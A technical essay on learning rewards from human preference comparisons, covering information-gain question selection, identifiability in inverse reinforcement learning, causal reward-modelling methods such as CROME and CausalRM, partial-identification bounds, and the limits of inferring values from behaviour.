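Comparisons cost money, so it makes sense to choose the most useful ones. Suppose a developer considers two hypotheses equally likely: readers value care, or readers value length. Under either, readers pick the answer with the valued feature 90% of the time. Comparing a long careful answer with a short careless one is useless, because 90% would pick the long careful one under both hypotheses. If readers compare a long careless answer with a short careful one instead, 90% will pick the long answer if they value length, but only 10% will if they value care. Each choice then provides 0.53 bits of information on average, where 1 bit would settle the question. Three choices in the same direction would put the odds at 729 to 1 in favor of one hypothesis.

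The quantity in this example is the expected information gain. With w for the unknown weights of the features and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, it is:

I = H(w) − E[H(w | choice)]

Uncertainty about which answer people will choose is a poor substitute. If two answers are equally long and equally careful, both hypotheses predict a 50/50 split, so the choice is as unpredictable as possible but doesn't help tell the hypotheses apart. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of answers with small differences in reward, on the grounds that these are the most ambiguous. Such pairs help separate correlated features if the answers have different strengths that cancel out, but not if the answers are alike. The method is meant to learn preferences from few labels rather than to separate features.

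The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of answers to compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats data collection as a sequence of experiments in which the developer picks both. In the medical example, the most useful person to ask about a specialised answer may be a non-expert. According to the review, many of these methods rely on local approximations to the reward model, and researchers have not fully studied how good these are for deep networks.

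Information gain also has a weakness, because it depends on what the system already believes. If earlier data have made the system confident about a spurious feature, it is unlikely to ask about that feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that first learn from human demonstrations. The method sorts features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant to the task. It keeps what the robot learned about the well-taught features, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. This concentrates the robot's uncertainty on the neglected features, so it asks mainly about those.

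In simulations, this improved performance over the standard method by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. In a study with 12 people, telling them which feature the robot was unsure about also helped. However, the study gave the robot the correct sorting, and in the simulations a wrong sorting made the robot perform worse until it had asked enough questions to recover. In simulations with only one neglected feature, telling people to focus on it helped at first but then made the results worse, because their answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. Similarly, one participant in the study was unsure how much priority to give the feature they were told about.

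*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) also changes the setting in which the robot asks its questions. The system draws several possible sets of weights from its current beliefs and works out what the robot would do if each were correct. It then looks for the pair of behaviours with the highest information gain. An outer search repeats this in many imagined environments, for example with gravel in place of grass on a delivery route, and picks the environment that best distinguishes the sets of weights. In a study with 25 people and six questions per task, the median correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.97 on a tabletop task and 0.78 on a navigation task. The better of two alternatives reached 0.75 and 0.57, though the difference on the tabletop task was not statistically significant. The nested search takes a lot of computation.

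Both methods start from a list of features, as the propositions do. They need only the part of the causal graph that links features to rewards.

### Whether diverse data would do as well

A sceptic could argue that developers should collect more varied data instead of using causal models, and some evidence supports this. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough to change what most agents learned. In the *CRED* simulations, random behaviour in randomly varied environments did as well as the designed questions on the navigation task, although people found the resulting comparisons harder to interpret.

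Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for language models in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on comparisons between the models' own answers. In one condition, an algorithm selected the prompts for which the model's answers were most uncertain, and then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implied reward. In the other, they picked pairs at random. AI judges preferred the resulting models about equally often, but selection made each round of training about 20 times slower. However, selection protected one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. With one of the judges, its average score on standard benchmarks fell by 12.4 points under random choice and by 0.4 under selection.

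The study tested only one selection rule, which wasn't designed to separate correlated features. It also didn't test the models on data in which a correlation had been broken. The results are a good reason to doubt that general-purpose selection is worthwhile, but they provide little evidence about targeted comparisons.

Varied data can also lack the features that matter. Zhang and colleagues collected answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models and classified the values in them along two dimensions from a long-running international survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus an emphasis on economic and physical security, which the survey calls survival values. People in every country varied widely on both, but the models' answers in English nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Four answers from the same model included one with traditional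 values only 15% of the time, and one with survival values 30% of the time. Someone who would have liked a religious reply to a message about grief usually wouldn't have been offered one.

Four common training methods failed to learn these preferences from existing data, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Sampling the answers more randomly didn't reliably help, since different words can express the same values. Zhang and colleagues got much better results by asking a single model to write four answers that represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose to 53%. All four training methods then did substantially better.

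This result partly supports the sceptic, because the researchers fixed the problem with an instruction that asked for diversity in general and named no particular values. But they found the problem, and confirmed that the instruction had helped, by measuring two features they had reason to think important. Without a list of candidate features, they could not have seen that answers from 21 models lacked the relevant kind of diversity.

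### Combinations that nobody can produce

A more serious objection is that some of the missing data may be impossible to collect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar mention answers that are both complete and succinct, which are rare because complete answers are usually long. Some combinations are rare only because of habit, and a developer can ask for them, as in the case of traditional values. Others may be impossible. If two features always occur together, hypotheses that differ only in how much of the preference they attribute to each feature make the same predictions. This does no harm as long as the features stay together, but a new technology or setting could separate them.

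Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that data from several environments may make up for missing overlap. Most of the theory on learning from several environments concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour instead of from comparisons. For example, someone who walks through a park to a café every day may like the park, the café or both. Seeing where the person walks after the café moves might show which, whereas another year of observing the same walk would not.

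Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this precise for agents that mostly choose the best action but sometimes choose others. Let π(a|s) be the observed probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability of moving to state s′, γ the discount on future rewards, and λ the degree of randomness in the agent's choices. For any function v at all, the following reward explains the behaviour perfectly:

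f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

The function v is how much the agent expects to gain from each state onwards. Behaviour in one environment can't determine it, because an action may be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so knowing the behaviour perfectly gives only 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 undetermined.

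Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can remove this freedom. If two agents have the same reward but face sufficiently different environments, or discount the future differently, their behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that a developer can use to check whether the difference is sufficient. A matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discounts must have rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. In the example with 10 states, the matrix represents 40 equations in 20 unknowns, and its rank must be 19 rather than 20 because the constant remains undetermined. Rolland, Viano and colleagues also show that the reward is easier to identify if it is a weighted sum of a few features,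 an assumption that plays a similar role to latent sufficiency for text.

A developer could in principle run this check before collecting any data. But the theory assumes that the agents behave almost optimally and that the developer knows how each environment works. Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank of a matrix, and two environments that barely differ may pass the test but still give unreliable estimates.

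*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to comparisons and other kinds of feedback. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous if the behaviours possible there don't vary in every relevant way. The paper's algorithm repeatedly picks the environment that rules out the most remaining rewards, then picks feedback within the chosen environments in the same way. On small grid-based tasks, the rewards learned from this feedback led to almost perfect behaviour in new layouts, while those learned from the same amount of randomly sampled feedback did not.

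Random sampling used about as many environments as the algorithm, and usually slightly more, so the improvement came from the algorithm's choice of environments and questions. In a task with lava to avoid, for instance, randomly chosen pairs of paths rarely differed in whether they touched the lava. However, the algorithm has an unrealistic advantage because it assumes a teacher who already knows the true reward. The experiments therefore show how much a good selection could achieve, but not how to find one when the preferences are unknown.

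Behaviour also can't reveal some preferences, however many environments it is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that if some part of the world changes independently of everything the agents do, observing more agents never identifies the full reward. For example, if people can't change the weather, a liking for sunshine adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect what anybody does. An AI system trained on such behaviour would have no information about this preference, which would matter if the system could ever influence the weather. Comparisons can fill this gap, because a developer can ask people to choose between a sunny outcome and a rainy one even if nobody can bring either about.

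## Learning which features cause a preference

The methods for choosing comparisons start from a list of features and a way to measure each one. For a simulated robot, a programmer can usually supply both, but a system that receives text or images has to extract the features itself. Causal representation learning aims to do this, but raw data alone isn't enough.

### Why raw data are not enough

Suppose the care (C) and length (L) of answers are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two other variables:

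U = (C + L) / √2

V = (C − L) / √2

U and V are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. We can compute C and L from U and V, so a model that builds answers from U and V can produce the same answers, equally often, as one that builds them from C and L. No amount of unlabelled text can show which pair the writers controlled. The two models still differ on interventions. If an editor lengthens an answer and changes nothing else, only L changes in the model built on C and L, but both U and V change in the other.

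Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that this problem is general. Any two or more independent factors with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many invertible ways that make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the overall distribution unchanged. A method that receives only the finished texts or images therefore can't distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones.

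Locatello and colleagues proved the theorem only for independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones. The theorem also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real data may have a structure that suits a method's inductive biases. To see whether existing methods benefit from this, they trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. Random starting values and training settings seemed to affect the results more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels, and no evidence that well-separated factors reduced the data needed for later tasks.

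The choice of variables matters less for predicting preferences when overlap is good. If people value answers at 2C, they also value them at √2(U + V), because the two expressions are always equal. The choice matters more when some combinations are missing from the data, because a learner then has to extrapolate the reward to them, and the result may depend on whether it treats U and V as separate causes or C as the only cause.

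Additional information can settle which variables are right. If an editor adds one unit of length to every answer in a second batch, the mean of L rises by 1 and the mean of C stays the same. In the other model, the mean of U rises by 0.71 and the mean of V falls by 0.71. A method that assumes each new environment changes only one factor will therefore choose C and L. Less controlled changes between environments can also help if the method can assume that something, such as the effect of care on approval, stays fixed.

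Labels are more direct, since a person can score some answers for care. A follow-up study, *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019), found that very few labels were enough to pick out good models, even when the labels were imprecise, and that using the labels during training worked better still.

Preference comparisons label only the total reward, so they don't show which features caused a preference. Researchers have tried to supply this information with artificial examples, stated reasons for preferences, and assumptions about how causal and spurious features differ.

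### Counterfactual examples

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, let a language model decide which features are causal. Their method, CROME, assumes that the true reward depends only on the question and on a few causal attributes of the answer, such as factuality and relevance. All other attributes are spurious, and nobody has to list them. CROME creates its training data in four steps:

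1. A language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the causal attributes.
2. It rewrites existing answers to make them better or worse on one attribute, with as few other changes as possible. The better version counts as the preferred answer.
3. CROME pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels the result a tie.
4. It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

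The ties are there because the rewrites are imperfect. Rewriting an answer to make it clearer may also make it longer, so a reward model trained only on rewrites could still learn to reward length. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is useful, but one is still longer. Labeling them a tie trains the reward model not to reward length alone.

With σ and r as before, the training loss is:

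Loss = −Σ log σ(r(better) − r(worse)) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

The first sum covers the original comparisons and the rewrites. The second covers the ties and is smallest when the two rewards are equal. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments.

Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs. They compared CROME with a standard reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. The table shows accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B that receive both answers at once and predict which is better.

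| Category | Standard | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

CROME had the highest average in all six combinations of language model and reward model type, but RRM did better on hard chat in three of them. On a benchmark that rewords answers without changing their meaning, CROME beat the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording. Its accuracy there was about 20% lower than on RewardBench, a slightly smaller drop than RRM's 22%. Reward models trained with the rewrites but without neutral pairs were less robust, so the neutral pairs seem to help.

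Some of the improvement probably comes from the language model's judgement of quality. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 percentage points to 2.6. They take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method also matters.

The paper also proves that, under ideal conditions, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious attributes, which would be valuable because an answer may have thousands of them. But the proof assumes that the rewrites are perfect and that no causal attribute influences a spurious one. The example of clarity and length violates the second assumption, and the paper acknowledges such effects when it explains why ties are necessary. Even with the ties, a reward model could in principle ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it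 in relevant ones.

A more basic limitation is that a language model lists CROME's causal attributes, and people are never asked which attributes matter to them. CROME assumes that these attributes would affect the reward in the same way with different labellers. That is reasonable for factual errors, but less so for the technical language that medical experts like and patients dislike. If the language model lists an attribute that people don't value, the reward model will learn from the rewrites to give higher scores for it.

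### Stated reasons

People can also say why they prefer something. Hwang et al. use such reasons in ReCouPLe, a method for robots. It represents recorded behaviours, task descriptions and reasons as vectors, written φ, θ and ψ respectively. A fixed language model supplies θ and ψ, so training changes only the network that produces φ. The reward is the inner product φ·θ.

ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it:

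φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits in the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. One part of the training loss applies the Bradley–Terry model to r∥ alone, so that the stated reason has to explain the choice. Another part restricts r⊥, which should be equal for the two behaviours in the strict version, while the looser version only requires the difference in r∥ to exceed the difference in r⊥. A further term limits r∥'s share of the reward, so that training doesn't push everything into it.

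In an invented example with two dimensions, let ψ = (1, 0) and θ = (0.8, 0.6). Behaviour A has φ = (2, 1) and behaviour B has φ = (1, 3), so their total rewards θ·φ are 2.2 for A and 2.6 for B. A person prefers A because its cube is larger. The reason-aligned rewards agree with this choice, at 1.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The total favours B because the rest of the reward is 0.6 for A and 1.8 for B, and the strict version trains the network to close that gap.

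Hwang et al. tested this with simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in the Pick task and always blue in the Place task, and the test swapped the colours. Another experiment used two pushing tasks, Push and Push-Wall. During training, a blue background accompanied the better behaviour in one task and the worse behaviour in the other, and the test swapped these too. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly after the swap.

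| Training | Pick (cubes) | Place (cubes) | Push | Push-Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Two tasks, reasons, strict version | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Two tasks, reasons, looser version | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

On Pick, adding a second task raised accuracy from 0.54 to 0.60, and adding reasons raised it further to 0.82. In the background experiment, the models trained without reasons scored well below 0.5, which suggests they were mostly following the background. The looser version raised accuracy from 0.23 to 0.79 on Push and from 0.11 to 0.90 on Push-Wall.

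The second task is probably essential to the method. The reason-aligned reward equals (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/|ψ|², so the same quantity, φ·ψ, has to explain the choices in both tasks. Size can explain both, but redness can't, because the preferred cube is red in one task and blue in the other. With only the Pick task, the loss wouldn't stop the network from placing redness in the direction of "the cube is larger". A reason therefore helps the system use variation between tasks but doesn't replace it.

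The benefit also depends on the setting. With four cube tasks, the model without reasons improved to 0.71 on Pick, compared with 0.77 for the strict version, and it outscored the strict version on one of the other tasks. But when the robots worked from camera images, the Pick scores with four tasks were 0.53 without reasons and 0.96 with them. The strict version did best when every choice had the same reason, and the looser version when reasons varied, so a developer would need some idea of how much the reasons vary before choosing a version.

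ReCouPLe doesn't need a reason for every choice. The strict version still scored 0.78 on Pick when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, and it scored 0.87 when the reason was worded in 16 different ways.

A program, not people, generated both the preferences and the reasons in these experiments. It based both on the size of the cube or the simulator's reward, so every reason was relevant to the reward. Hwang et al. acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. People may also give a reason that sounds good but had little to do with their choice, and the method would then train the reward model on the wrong feature.

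### Separating causal from spurious factors

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without reasons and artificial examples. Their method, CausalRM, starts from the vector with which a language model represents a question and answer. An encoder turns it into two shorter vectors, one for causal factors and one for non-causal factors. Training then combines four elements:

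- The reward depends only on the causal vector.
- A decoder has to rebuild the original vector from both parts, so that together they keep most of the information.
- A second network, the adversary, learns to predict preferences from the non-causal vector, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.
- Two penalties limit how much information each vector can carry.

The paper includes an identifiability theorem, which sets out when the causal factors are recoverable in principle. It assumes that the causal and non-causal factors together determine the representation of the question and answer, and that nothing is lost in the process. The reward must depend only on the causal factors, and in the same way in every environment. Environments may differ only in their spurious factors. Three further conditions are:

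- **Sufficient variability:** take any set of situations whose definition involves the spurious factors. At least two environments must give that set different probabilities.
- **Invariance:** the learned causal vector has the same distribution in every environment.
- **Minimal sufficiency:** the true causal factors contain everything relevant to the reward and nothing superfluous, and the learned vector also contains everything relevant.

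The proof is by contradiction. If the learned vector depended on a spurious factor, its distribution would differ between some environments by the first condition, which would violate the second. The learned vector must therefore be a function of the true causal factors alone. If that function gave the same output for two different values of the causal factors, the learned vector would be a shorter summary that still predicted the reward, so the true factors would not be minimal. The function must therefore be invertible.

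The theorem recovers the causal factors only as a group. Factuality and clarity could still be mixed together, like C and L in U and V, so the result is not a list of named causes. The conditions are also hard to meet. For example, data from medical experts and from patients would probably differ in the questions' content as well as in spurious features.

A larger problem is that the theorem doesn't describe the training procedure. CausalRM trains on a single dataset without environment labels, so nothing enforces invariance between environments. The adversary doesn't solve this, because it removes from the non-causal vector anything that predicts preferences, including spurious features. In the example of the careful and careless writers, an adversary could predict approval from length, so training would push length out of the non-causal vector and possibly into the causal one. The information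 penalty might then remove length, unless care was measured with noise, which would make length useful for predicting approval.

In most of Yang and colleagues' tests, CausalRM nevertheless did better than a standard reward model and two other methods that learn representations, GoalRM and InfoRM. The table shows average accuracy on answer pairs.

| Reward model | Maths, same source | Maths, other datasets | Dialogue, same source | Dialogue, other datasets |
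|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 83.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 82.2% | 71.1% | 60.7% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 82.5% | 70.8% | 59.8% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 85.6% | 72.3% | 62.3% |

Language models trained against CausalRM also solved 74.0% of maths problems from the same source, compared with 72.5% for GoalRM and 67.8% for the standard reward model. These results don't establish how well such improvements hold up under stronger optimisation.

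In another test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. Training on this data instead of clean data lowered CausalRM's average accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and the standard model's by 11.4, on test data where the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. CausalRM's average reward also varied much less with the length of maths answers than the standard model's did. However, the researchers observed length without changing it, and longer solutions may belong to harder problems.

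The clearest causal test changed only the final answer to a maths problem. When a correct answer was made wrong, CausalRM's reward fell in 86% of cases, against 65% for the standard model. When a wrong answer was made correct, the reward rose at almost the same rates. This is good evidence that CausalRM responds more reliably to a real cause of the reward, but it doesn't show that the training procedure separates causes from spurious features in general.

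The information penalties appear to account for much of the improvement. Removing both penalties lowered accuracy on the other maths datasets by 11.0 percentage points, whereas removing the adversary lowered it by 4.1. The penalties may help because a reward model that can keep only a little information retains fewer weak correlates, whether or not it has identified any causes.

### Recovering the question from the answer

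A different approach is to assume what the cause is from the start. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) assume that a good answer reflects the intention behind the question. Their method, CARP, trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the question from the answer alone. They then use the reconstruction error as an extra signal when training the reward model, since a low error indicates that the answer addresses the question.

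They trained the decoder on 20,000 questions with four answers each. The answers to a question share its intention but differ in style, so these differences should largely average out. The supporting theory assumes that style is independent of the question and that an answer's representation is the sum of intention and style. The first assumption is doubtful, since the best style depends on the task.

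In 87.7% of cases, the decoder gave a lower error to an original answer than to a version that a language model had made longer or more flattering. It did no better than chance, at 48.7%, at telling answers that people had preferred from those they had rejected. It therefore seems to measure something other than human preference, as Lu and colleagues intended. They still rely on comparisons for the rest of the reward.

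With this signal, the accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B rose from 83.2% to 86.8% on RewardBench. A smaller model improved from 72.5% to 74.5%, but RRM reached 75.5%. Accuracy on safety questions fell for both models, by 1.5 and 4.2 percentage points. A good reply to a harmful request is often a refusal, which departs from the intention behind the request. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off in extreme cases, which only partly solves the problem. They also note that an answer can be on topic but false.

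### A test on a simple physical system

Causal representation learning may be too immature for something as complicated as human preferences. The best evidence for this comes from *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025). The researchers used a light tunnel, a long box with a coloured lamp at one end, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters determine what the instruments record. The researchers chose these five settings themselves, so they could check whether a method recovered them from the recordings.

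They tested one method from each of three families. Each received about as much help as its theory requires:

- **Contrastive learning** uses data from interventions on each cause in turn. It assumes that the causes form a linear SCM with normally distributed noise, and that each combination of causes always produces the same image.
- **Multiview learning** uses several kinds of recording of the same situation and tries to recover the causes they share. In this test, the researchers specified which causes each group of recordings shared.
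- **CITRIS** uses recordings over time and receives information about which cause somebody intervened on at each step.

Gamella and colleagues ran the contrastive method on 60,000 real images. The correlation between the causes it recovered and the true ones averaged only 0.29, where 1 would be perfect. When they replaced the real images with noise-free simulated ones, the correlation rose to 0.89. They conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in how causes produce images.

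The multiview method recovered the colours from the camera and the light sensors, but not the angles of the filters. This was surprising, because the angle sensors recorded the angles almost exactly. The method learned to extract the angles from those sensors but not from the images. CITRIS failed to recover the causes. It scored 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, where 1 is a perfect score.

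Noise can't fully explain the poor results of the last two methods, which did about as badly without it. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and training problems. They reproduced experiments from the original papers and consulted some of the methods' developers to rule out their own mistakes, but they couldn't test every network design. They argue that theory is no longer the only obstacle and that the field needs more work on reliable implementations.

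The researchers generated the causal relations between the settings artificially, so the test examines only how causes turn into recordings. It also covers only three methods, chosen partly because their code was available. After discussions with Locatello and colleagues, the researchers corrected the paper, mainly to clarify whether different settings always produce different images and to fix a statement about how they scored the multiview method. The corrected version still concludes that all three methods failed to recover the causes consistently.

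Later work has done more to extend the testing than to answer the criticism. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers realistic simulated scenes with known causes, because earlier tests tended to be realistic or precise but not both. *CIDER-FM* (2026) uses data from the light tunnel to predict how the red light affects a sensor, but the colour settings are already available as variables, so it avoids the difficult step of finding them.

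### What the methods assume about the causes

The methods for learning rewards are not equally exposed to this objection, because they make different assumptions about the causes before training starts.

| Method | Assumption about the causes |
|---|---|
| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | A language model can list them and change them one at a time, and they are the same for all labellers. |
| ReCouPLe (Hwang et al.) | The stated reason names the cause, and a language model represents similar reasons in similar ways. |
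| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | They are separable from spurious features and contain everything relevant to the reward. |
| CARP (Lu and colleagues) | The main cause is how well the answer reflects the question's intention, and style is independent of that intention. |

The light tunnel results matter most for CausalRM, which has to find its causal factors without any description of them. But it learns something about the reward from every comparison, and the methods tested in the tunnel had no such information. The results also count against Moreno Casares's original plan to have a system learn its concepts from raw data.

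CROME and ReCouPLe largely avoid the difficulty by using concepts that already have names in language. This fits another result from the light tunnel, where an ordinary network trained with labels reliably recovered the colours and angles from images. The main risk for these two methods is that people don't care about the named concept. A developer can check this with a fairly small set of comparisons that vary only the named attribute. If people prefer the supposedly better version only about half the time, the language model has probably listed an attribute they don't value. Separating the results by user group would also show whether the same causes apply to every group.

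## Representing what the data cannot settle

A system that has found the right causes may still be unsure how strongly they affect a preference, or whether it has the right model at all. Moreno Casares claims that SCMs can maintain uncertainty. They can represent some of this uncertainty, but representing doubt about the model itself requires more than an SCM.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

In the example of the careful and careless writers, readers approve of 90% of careful answers. The noise term accounts for the other 10%, which may reflect tiredness or unusual tastes. This random variation doesn't shrink with more data. After a million judgements, a developer would know the 90% figure very precisely but still couldn't tell whether the next reader would approve.

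If nobody records care, it becomes an unobserved common cause of length and approval. Causal diagrams usually show this as a two-headed arrow between the two variables. The arrow doesn't show how strong the shared influence is, but a developer can tell from the diagram alone that records of length and approval don't determine how approval would change if an editor lengthened every answer.

Neither a noise term nor a two-headed arrow expresses doubt about whether the model has the right graph or the right reward. For that, the system needs a prior probability for each of several candidate models, and Bayes' rule to update them:

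P(model | data) ∝ P(data | model) × P(model)

Suppose the system considers two models equally likely. In one, readers value care, and in the other they value length. Both predict that readers will approve of 82% of the long answers in the record, so adding more answers to the record won't make one model more likely than the other. But if an editor made every answer long, approval would be 50% under the first model and 82% under the second. The average is 66%, which neither model predicts, so the system should keep the two predictions separate.

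The number of candidate models grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables allow 25 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so in practice a system has to approximate. The kind of ensemble that Shah and colleagues suggest is one approximation that takes little compute. But models trained on the same data can share a mistake. In the earlier example of content measured with noise, every member of a large, well-trained ensemble would give length a weight of about 0.73, so the ensemble would appear confident despite the error.

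### Calculating how much is unknown

A developer can sometimes calculate the range of answers the data allow. Suppose 60% of raters saw a formal answer, and 70% of them approved. The other 40% saw a plain answer, and half of them approved. The developer wants to know what share of raters would have approved if everyone had seen the formal answer.

If raters were assigned answers at random, the best estimate is 70%. But raters may have influenced which answer they saw, for example by how they worded their questions, as with the medical experts. In that case, the raters who saw the plain answer might have judged the formal one quite differently.

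*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) describes a method for this situation that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. It splits the unknown rate by what people actually saw:

P(approve if formal) = P(approve if formal | saw formal) × P(saw formal) + P(approve if formal | saw plain) × P(saw plain)

The data provide every number except the rate at which people who saw the plain answer would have approved of the formal one. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so the formal answer's overall approval rate lies between 0.7 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 42% and 0.7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4 = 82%.

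Collecting ten times as many judgements in the same way would make the 60% and the 70% more precise, but the range would stay 40 points wide. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified when the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value of it.

By the same method, approval would be between 20% and 80% if everyone had seen the plain answer. Switching everyone from plain to formal answers could therefore change approval by anything from a 38-point drop to a 62-point rise. For yes-or-no outcomes, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so without further assumptions we can't tell from the data whether formality raises or lowers approval.

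Assumptions can narrow the range:

| Assumption | Approval if everyone saw the formal answer |
|---|---|
| None | 42–82% |
| Anyone who approves of the plain answer would also approve of the formal one | 62–82% |
| The formal answer would be no more popular with those who saw the plain one than with those who saw it | 42–70% |
| Both | 62–70% |

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range, as the table does, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on which assumption. Stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, which Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*. The first assumption here would be wrong if some people dislike formality, as patients may dislike technical language.

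A developer can also use sensitivity analysis, which means assuming a limit on the confounding and varying that limit. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) treats this as the main alternative to bounds with minimal assumptions. If the two groups' approval of the formal answer differs by at most 20 points, the overall rate lies between 62% and 78%. If the developer also knows that 55% of all raters would approve of the plain answer, then the formal answer has the higher approval rate unless the groups differ by more than 37.5 points. The developer can then judge whether so large a difference is plausible.

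An SCM helps here because its diagram shows where a range is needed. An ordinary reward model trained on the same data would predict a single figure, 70%.

### Separating values from mistakes

These bounds concern what people would approve of. People's values are harder to establish, because a choice depends both on those values and on how well the person acts on them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two.

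"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is a decision procedure that turns any reward function into behaviour. The AI system has to find a pair that fits the person's policy π, so that p(R) = π. The paper assumes that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, in order to set aside ordinary problems of learning.

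Many pairs of a planner and a reward function fit a person's observed behaviour perfectly. The person could be a perfect maximiser whose reward is 1 for each action they actually take and 0 for every other action. They could also be a perfect minimiser, who always picks the action with the lowest reward, and have the opposite reward function. Or they could value nothing and act this way regardless. Every possible reward function fits when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour.

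The same reversal is possible with comparisons. Let β be a factor in the Bradley–Terry formula for how reliably someone picks the better answer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have rewards of 2 and 1 and β is 1, the person picks A 73% of the time. The person also picks A 73% of the time if the rewards are −2 and −1 and β is −1. The standard formula avoids this ambiguity only by requiring β to be positive.

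More varied data don't help here, because the system can already predict the person's behaviour in every situation, including any created by changing what the person sees. Cao and colleagues' result about two environments applies only to agents that act almost optimally.

The potential harm is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, there is some reward compatible with the data under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

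Preferring the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal sensibly from someone who wants the reverse and gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits also generates the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The three strange pairs above need only the policy and a few brief instructions, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit. The opposite of any sensible pair needs just two extra minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner, so it is almost as simple as the original.

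The proof assumes a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language that expresses the right pair in a single symbol, but they would first need to know which pair is right. Measures of complexity that include running time don't solve the problem either.

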